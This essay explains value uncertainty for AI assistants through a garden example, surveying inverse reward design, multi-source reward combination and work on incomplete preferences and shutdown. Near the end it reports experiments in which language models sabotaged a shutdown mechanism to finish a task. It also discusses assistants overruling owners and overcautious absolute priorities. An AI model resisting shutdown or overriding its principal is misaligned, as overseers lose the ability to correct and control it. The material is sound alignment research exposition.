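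The catch-all doesn't help while conditions stay familiar. After the owner weeded by hand on three breezy days, its probability fell from 1% to 0.6%, because the frog theory predicted her choices so well. A long run of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete if the same few circumstances kept recurring. The assistant could check which circumstances have never varied. It had never seen the owner choose on a still day, and the first still day was the first when protecting frogs and protecting bees required different actions.

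Conflict between sources of evidence is another sign that the true values are missing from the list. If she remarks that she has never cared for frogs, the assistant will weigh this against her behaviour. Even if it assumes such remarks are right 90% of the time, it will remain 97% sure that she loves frogs and decide that she misspoke. Her remark and her behaviour are both good evidence, and they conflict only because the assistant's list leaves out bees.

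### What an omission costs

Suppose the designers add a third utility function with a probability of 1% and scale down the other two to make room. The new function agrees that weeding is worth 6. If it rates spraying at *v*, the average value of spraying becomes

0.99 × 7.32 + 0.01 × *v*,

which falls below 6 once *v* is below about −125. At *v* = −200, spraying averages 5.25 and the assistant should weed. Leaving the function out would cost 0.75 points on average, judged by the longer list. (A function that objects only to dead frogs would have to rate them below about −660 to have the same effect, because they die in only a fifth of cases.)

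So there is a good case for listing severe possibilities even when they are 99% likely to be false. But a hypothesis with almost no support can also determine the decision, as an improbable moral theory can. At a probability of one in a million, it would do so if it rated spraying below about −1.3 million, and anyone can write down a hypothesis like that. Someone else can write down one that rates pulling weeds by hand just as low. The assistant's choice will then depend on which of the two hypotheses it considers slightly more probable, and hardly at all on what its owner probably wants.

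One response is to limit how low a utility can be. If no utility can fall below −30, a function with a probability of 1% can lower the average for spraying by at most 0.37, which isn't enough to change the decision. The function would need a probability of about 3.5% to do that. But the decision then depends heavily on the limit, which someone has to justify, as with any other choice of scale.

A better response, where it applies, is to check what else a severe hypothesis predicts. An owner who thought spraying would be a catastrophe would probably have locked the sprayer in the shed. If such an owner would do this 99.9% of the time, finding the shed open lowers the hypothesis's probability from 1% to about 0.001%. The function would then change the choice only if it rated spraying below about −131,000. This doesn't help with dangers the owner hasn't noticed.

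### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Designers often leave things out of a reward function because they are thinking of particular settings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should take this into account when it interprets the function. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through lava.

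Their method treats the stated reward function as an observation about the true one. If *g* is the stated reward function and *r* the true one,

P(*g* | *r*) ∝ exp(β × average value under *r* of what an agent pursuing *g* does in the designer's setting),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over *r*. Alice's map had no lava on it, so a true reward function that penalizes lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot should consider both about as likely as it did before reading her instructions. Likewise, if the garden's owner wrote "a clean bed is worth 10" when all her flower beds were far from water, the rule is no evidence about frogs, and the assistant's 0.3 should stay at 0.3.

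The calculation is hard because the agent has to compare *g* with every other reward function the designer could have written, and work out what an agent would do with each. Hadfield-Menell and Milli's group tried two approximations. The first compared *g* with only a sample of the alternatives. The second treated the behaviour that *g* produces on the training map as if the designer had demonstrated it.

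They tested the method on randomly generated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell, in four versions of the task:

- The robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava.
- It had two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.
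- It had no reading for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer's reward function was fitted to measurements of dirt, grass and target.
- It had a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, and so had to mislabel lava.

The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava reliably in the first two versions and nearly as reliably in the third, which used raw measurements. It could do this without being given the concept of lava because many reward functions that fitted Alice's map happened to penalize lava's unusual measurements. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which had often discarded what distinguished lava before the robot began to reason.

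Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produced this caution by having the robot sample reward functions and plan for the worst of them at each step. The distribution over reward functions was not enough by itself, because a robot that maximizes expected reward acts only on the average reward function. Like other cautious rules, planning for the worst case requires the reward functions to share a zero point. The researchers tried three zero points, and the best was the average of what the robot would have encountered on the training map.

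A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values and considered only weighted sums of them, its hypotheses would probably all be wrong. So the method corrects for what the designer failed to mention if the robot can represent it.

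They expected the next step to be asking the designer questions. Mindermann and colleagues pursued this in *Active Inverse Reward Design* in 2019. Two years later, another group adapted the idea to agents with two conflicting reward functions, whether stated or inferred.

### When two sources disagree

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from language will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from behaviour will be confident that she prefers cake. At least one of the programs relies on a false assumption. Perhaps she says she wants toast to impress her friends, or eats cake in moments of weakness.

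The usual method is to multiply the two likelihoods, which can give absurd results. In the garden, suppose one source puts the utility of dead frogs at −30 and the other at 8, each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is −11, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The assistant is now more certain than it would be with either source alone, even though −11 is almost impossible according to both.

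This matters most when the assistant is deciding whether to ask the owner. With a narrow estimate around −11, spraying is worth 5.8, so the assistant will weed. If the assistant instead gave −30 and 8 equal probability, spraying would still average 5.8, but a reliable answer from the owner would be worth 1.8 points, because half the time it would show that spraying is worth 9.6. With the narrow estimate, the same answer is worth about 0.005 points, so the assistant won't ask.

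Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a distribution that becomes wider when the sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds one from behaviour:

1. Draw a random proportion between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate an agent that pursues the first reward function in that proportion of runs and the second in the rest.
3. Find a single reward function that would explain all of those runs together, and add it to the distribution.
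4. Repeat with a new proportion.

An agent following any reward function from this distribution provably behaves, on average, like a mixture of agents following the two original reward functions. Judged by the true reward function, it therefore does no worse than an agent following the worse of the two. A method that doesn't know which source to trust can't guarantee more than this, but the guarantee helps little if both sources are badly wrong.

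A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for errors in separate parts of each reward function. It starts with every reward function that takes each part from one of the two sources, so it can represent someone who likes neither cake nor toast.

The researchers compared these methods in a simulated kitchen. The agent can make flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any step. It chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for lost options. The penalty is the average amount by which the action reduces what the agent could still achieve under each possible reward function. It applies to single actions, not whole plans, so the agent can begin an ambitious plan and pause before the irreversible step.

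In the first test, one source gave cake 3 points and the other gave toast 3, while both gave pasta 1. In the second test, both sources favoured cake.

| How the agent combines the sources | Sources disagree on cake and toast | Both sources favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two reward functions | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Multiplies normal distributions | Keeps the flour | Avoids making cake |
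| MIRD | Makes dough and pauses | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

Whether the agent was right to make dough depends on how its sources are wrong. If one of them is correct, the person wants cake or toast, and dough is useful for both. If each source overstates the value of the food it ranks highest, she may want pasta, and the agent should have kept the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that no method can handle both cases. The more an agent relies on what its sources agree about, the less protection it has when they share a mistake. In the garden example, both frog theories implied that spraying is harmless on a still day, and MIRD would have kept that conclusion.

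They left to later work both the use of such distributions to choose questions and any environment more realistic than the kitchen. Spizzirri (2026) reports in *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, that developers of large AI systems have largely moved on from inferring reward functions from behaviour and modelling a person's utility function as an unknown. The widely used methods train a reward model on people's rankings of answers, or train the system to follow written principles. Either method can omit something important, as Alice did.

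### Presuming that unfamiliar states are bad

A designer who can't list every value might still infer some of what the missing ones imply. One argument is that the present world is far better for people than a random arrangement of matter would be, because they evolved to live on this planet and have spent thousands of years arranging it to suit themselves. A large change made without regard to their values would almost certainly make it worse. An agent should therefore assume that any state far from its experience is probably bad and possibly terrible, until it has good evidence otherwise.

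The argument also implies that the agent can't rely entirely on asking people what they want, because they may have little idea how they would feel in a state they have never experienced. Before moving anyone to a city on Mars, an agent should find out whether they would be happy living there, and asking whether the idea appeals to them isn't enough.

Under this presumption, the assistant can still adopt a new method if it has enough evidence. Suppose a new mulch will be worth 9 if it is safe and −30 if it is not, against 6 for weeding. The assistant should use the mulch only if the odds that it is safe are better than 12 to 1. A presumption against unfamiliar methods might start those odds at 1 to 9, so the evidence has to improve them by a factor of 108. If a successful trial in a flowerpot is three times as likely with a safe mulch as with an unsafe one, five successes in a row are enough.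 An agent that cannot run such trials may do nothing at all.

Part of this reasoning already exists as a working method. In the kitchen test where both sources favoured cake, one source was a program that had inferred a liking for cake from the presence of a cake, since someone must have taken the trouble to make it.

The obvious objection to presuming that change is harmful is that it favours the status quo. Some unfamiliar things, such as anaesthetics and vaccines, turned out to be good. The world also suits some people much better than others, and it reflects the wishes of those with the power to arrange it, so people who are badly off have less reason to presume that change is harmful. The argument also assumes that people would already have brought about any state that was both reachable and predictably good. This is least convincing for a very capable agent, which is useful because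 it can reach states that people could not. The presumption is strongest against careless or irreversible changes, and weaker against changes that the affected people have asked for and can reverse.

### Values without a common measure

All these remedies assume that there is a true utility function, which the assistant would find if it had all possible evidence. *Value uncertainty*, which is about what people actually value rather than the moral theory they endorse, expresses doubt that anyone has a neat and lasting set of values from which to form a utility function.

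Spizzirri builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's stronger claim that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. On this view, there is no correct rate of exchange between them for further evidence to reveal. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, some pairs have no ranking, and every utility function on the assistant's list is false.

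The assistant can't account for the possibility that a person has no utility function by adding it to the list of hypotheses. As Spizzirri observes, being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. A hypothesis contributes to the expected value only through the number it gives each outcome, and this one gives no numbers.

Spizzirri considers the usual technical answer, which is to keep the values separate and discard an option only if another beats it on every value. The agent still has to choose among the rest. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the common measure, or pick arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which becomes impractical with many decisions. Asking people how they want such conflicts resolved doesn't solve the problem either, because those preferences are also values and can conflict in the same way.

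Another argument is that a capable system changes the world its values were written for. Designers may require an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. If users later become attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused, their approval no longer shows that they chose freely. The designers couldn't have listed the right rule, because they had no reason to distinguish approval from free choice. Spizzirri thinks regular retraining helps but only replaces one fixed target with a newer one.

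Spizzirri accepts that these philosophical arguments don't rule out some fixed specification that nobody has thought of yet, and the central argument depends on Berlin being right. People also have difficulty choosing from the remaining options. A person torn between two jobs eventually takes one without finding a common measure for comparing them. An assistant can do the same when it has to act, as long as it doesn't later treat its pick as evidence about what its owner values.

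### When people must choose between things they can't compare

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It assumes one person and one assistant whose only aim is to satisfy that person's preferences. The assistant learns these preferences by Bayesian updating from the choices the person reports. The person may have several utility functions at once, with no fixed way to combine them.

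Researchers usually ask people which of two options is better and don't let them answer that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues model someone in this position as choosing by a weighted average of her utility functions, with weights that vary a little each time. They prove that she will look to the assistant like a person with one utility function who makes random errors. The apparent errors are largest where her values conflict.

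Suppose the two utility columns in the garden example represent one owner's love of tidiness and her love of frogs. Spraying scores 3.6 points higher than weeding on tidiness and 4 points lower on frogs. She gives the two about equal weight on average, but the weight on tidiness varies between occasions with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so she chooses weeding about 59% of the time and spraying about 41%. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function, in which weeding is slightly better, will treat the 41% as errors. That exceeds the 32% error rate above which an owner lost her veto in the earlier calculation.

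This owner has made no errors. When both values favour the same option, she picks it every time. She reverses her choices because she is forced to answer a question that has no answer for her.

As in the off-switch game, an assistant that is certain of a person's utility function won't defer to her if she makes errors. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy preferences, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while assistants that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Forced choices are therefore harmful, because they make a perfectly consistent person seem to make errors, which gives an overconfident assistant a reason to overrule her.

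Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions together. The assistant then compares actions only by dominance, where one action dominates another if it is better on every function. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the assistant is uncertain. If the person makes errors, deferring is always dominated when the assistant is certain of her values, and may or may not be dominated when it is uncertain.

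An action that is never dominated may still not be the best one, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. When no action dominates, their assistant stays undecided and does nothing. They expect that having several functions to learn will make the assistant more uncertain and so more willing to defer, but deferring helps only if the person is there to decide.

### Absolute priorities

The same paper argues that some values should outrank others absolutely, and gives the example of an instruction to shut down. It describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

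Benavoli and colleagues set three conditions. An assistant told to shut down must never block it, and one told to keep running must never cause a shutdown. Third, preferences about the task must not depend on whether the assistant is on or off, and preferences about being on or off must not depend on the task. The third condition implies that the total utility is one number for shutdown plus another for the task. They prove that all three conditions can hold only if the number for shutdown depends on what the person has asked for.

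A bonus for obeying would ensure obedience only if it exceeded anything the assistant could gain by disobeying. If the assistant could gain 10 points on a task by disobeying, the bonus must be more than 10. If it could gain that much on each of a hundred tasks, the bonus must be more than 1,000, so no fixed bonus is enough for every case. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the assistant would have no reason to do its task well.

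Benavoli and colleagues replace the bonus with two layers. The assistant first compares actions by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. These preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower value can outweigh the higher one. The researchers recommend building in the top layer and learning only the lower one. If an assistant learned both layers from examples that didn't record what the person had asked for, it would adopt whichever setting people had preferred more often.

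Absolute priorities work badly when the top layer involves risk. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an assistant with "do not kill" in its top layer might refuse to fetch coffee by car. If sparing the frogs came first in the garden, the assistant would weed even if the chance of drift were one in a billion. This is the most extreme form of the earlier problem of severe hypotheses, because the loss now outweighs everything else at any probability. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, just as an airline has a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot switches off.

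### What is left of the expected value

If these arguments are right, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer applies, because incomparable options violate completeness and absolute priorities violate continuity. But the assistant can still average over the wind separately for each value. Spraying then scores 9.6 for tidiness and 2 for frogs, weeding scores 6 and 6, and doing nothing scores 0 and 0. Doing nothing is worse on both values, so the assistant can rule it out, which leaves the other two options, as Levi's rule did.

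Probabilities can sometimes settle the rest. Suppose the assistant is unsure how much frogs matter within the second value, and thinks there is a 30% chance that dead frogs are worth −30 and a 70% chance that they are worth 3. Spraying then averages 6.6 for frogs and 9.6 for tidiness. This beats weeding on both, so the assistant can spray without an exchange rate between the two. If the chances were equal, spraying would average 5.3 for frogs, and the probabilities would no longer settle the choice.

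With layers, the assistant works out expected values one layer at a time. If obeying the owner comes first and she has vetoed the spray, the assistant compares only the remaining actions and prefers weeding, which has an expected value of 6, to doing nothing, which has an expected value of 0.

Benavoli and colleagues also advise having the assistant learn directly how a person rates each action, instead of modelling her probabilities and utilities separately. This allows for people whose preferences don't divide neatly into beliefs and values. But an owner who has never noticed the drift will rate spraying highly, and an assistant that learns only her ratings will learn her mistake along with her values. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail when the two sides hold different beliefs about the world, and leave that case to future work.
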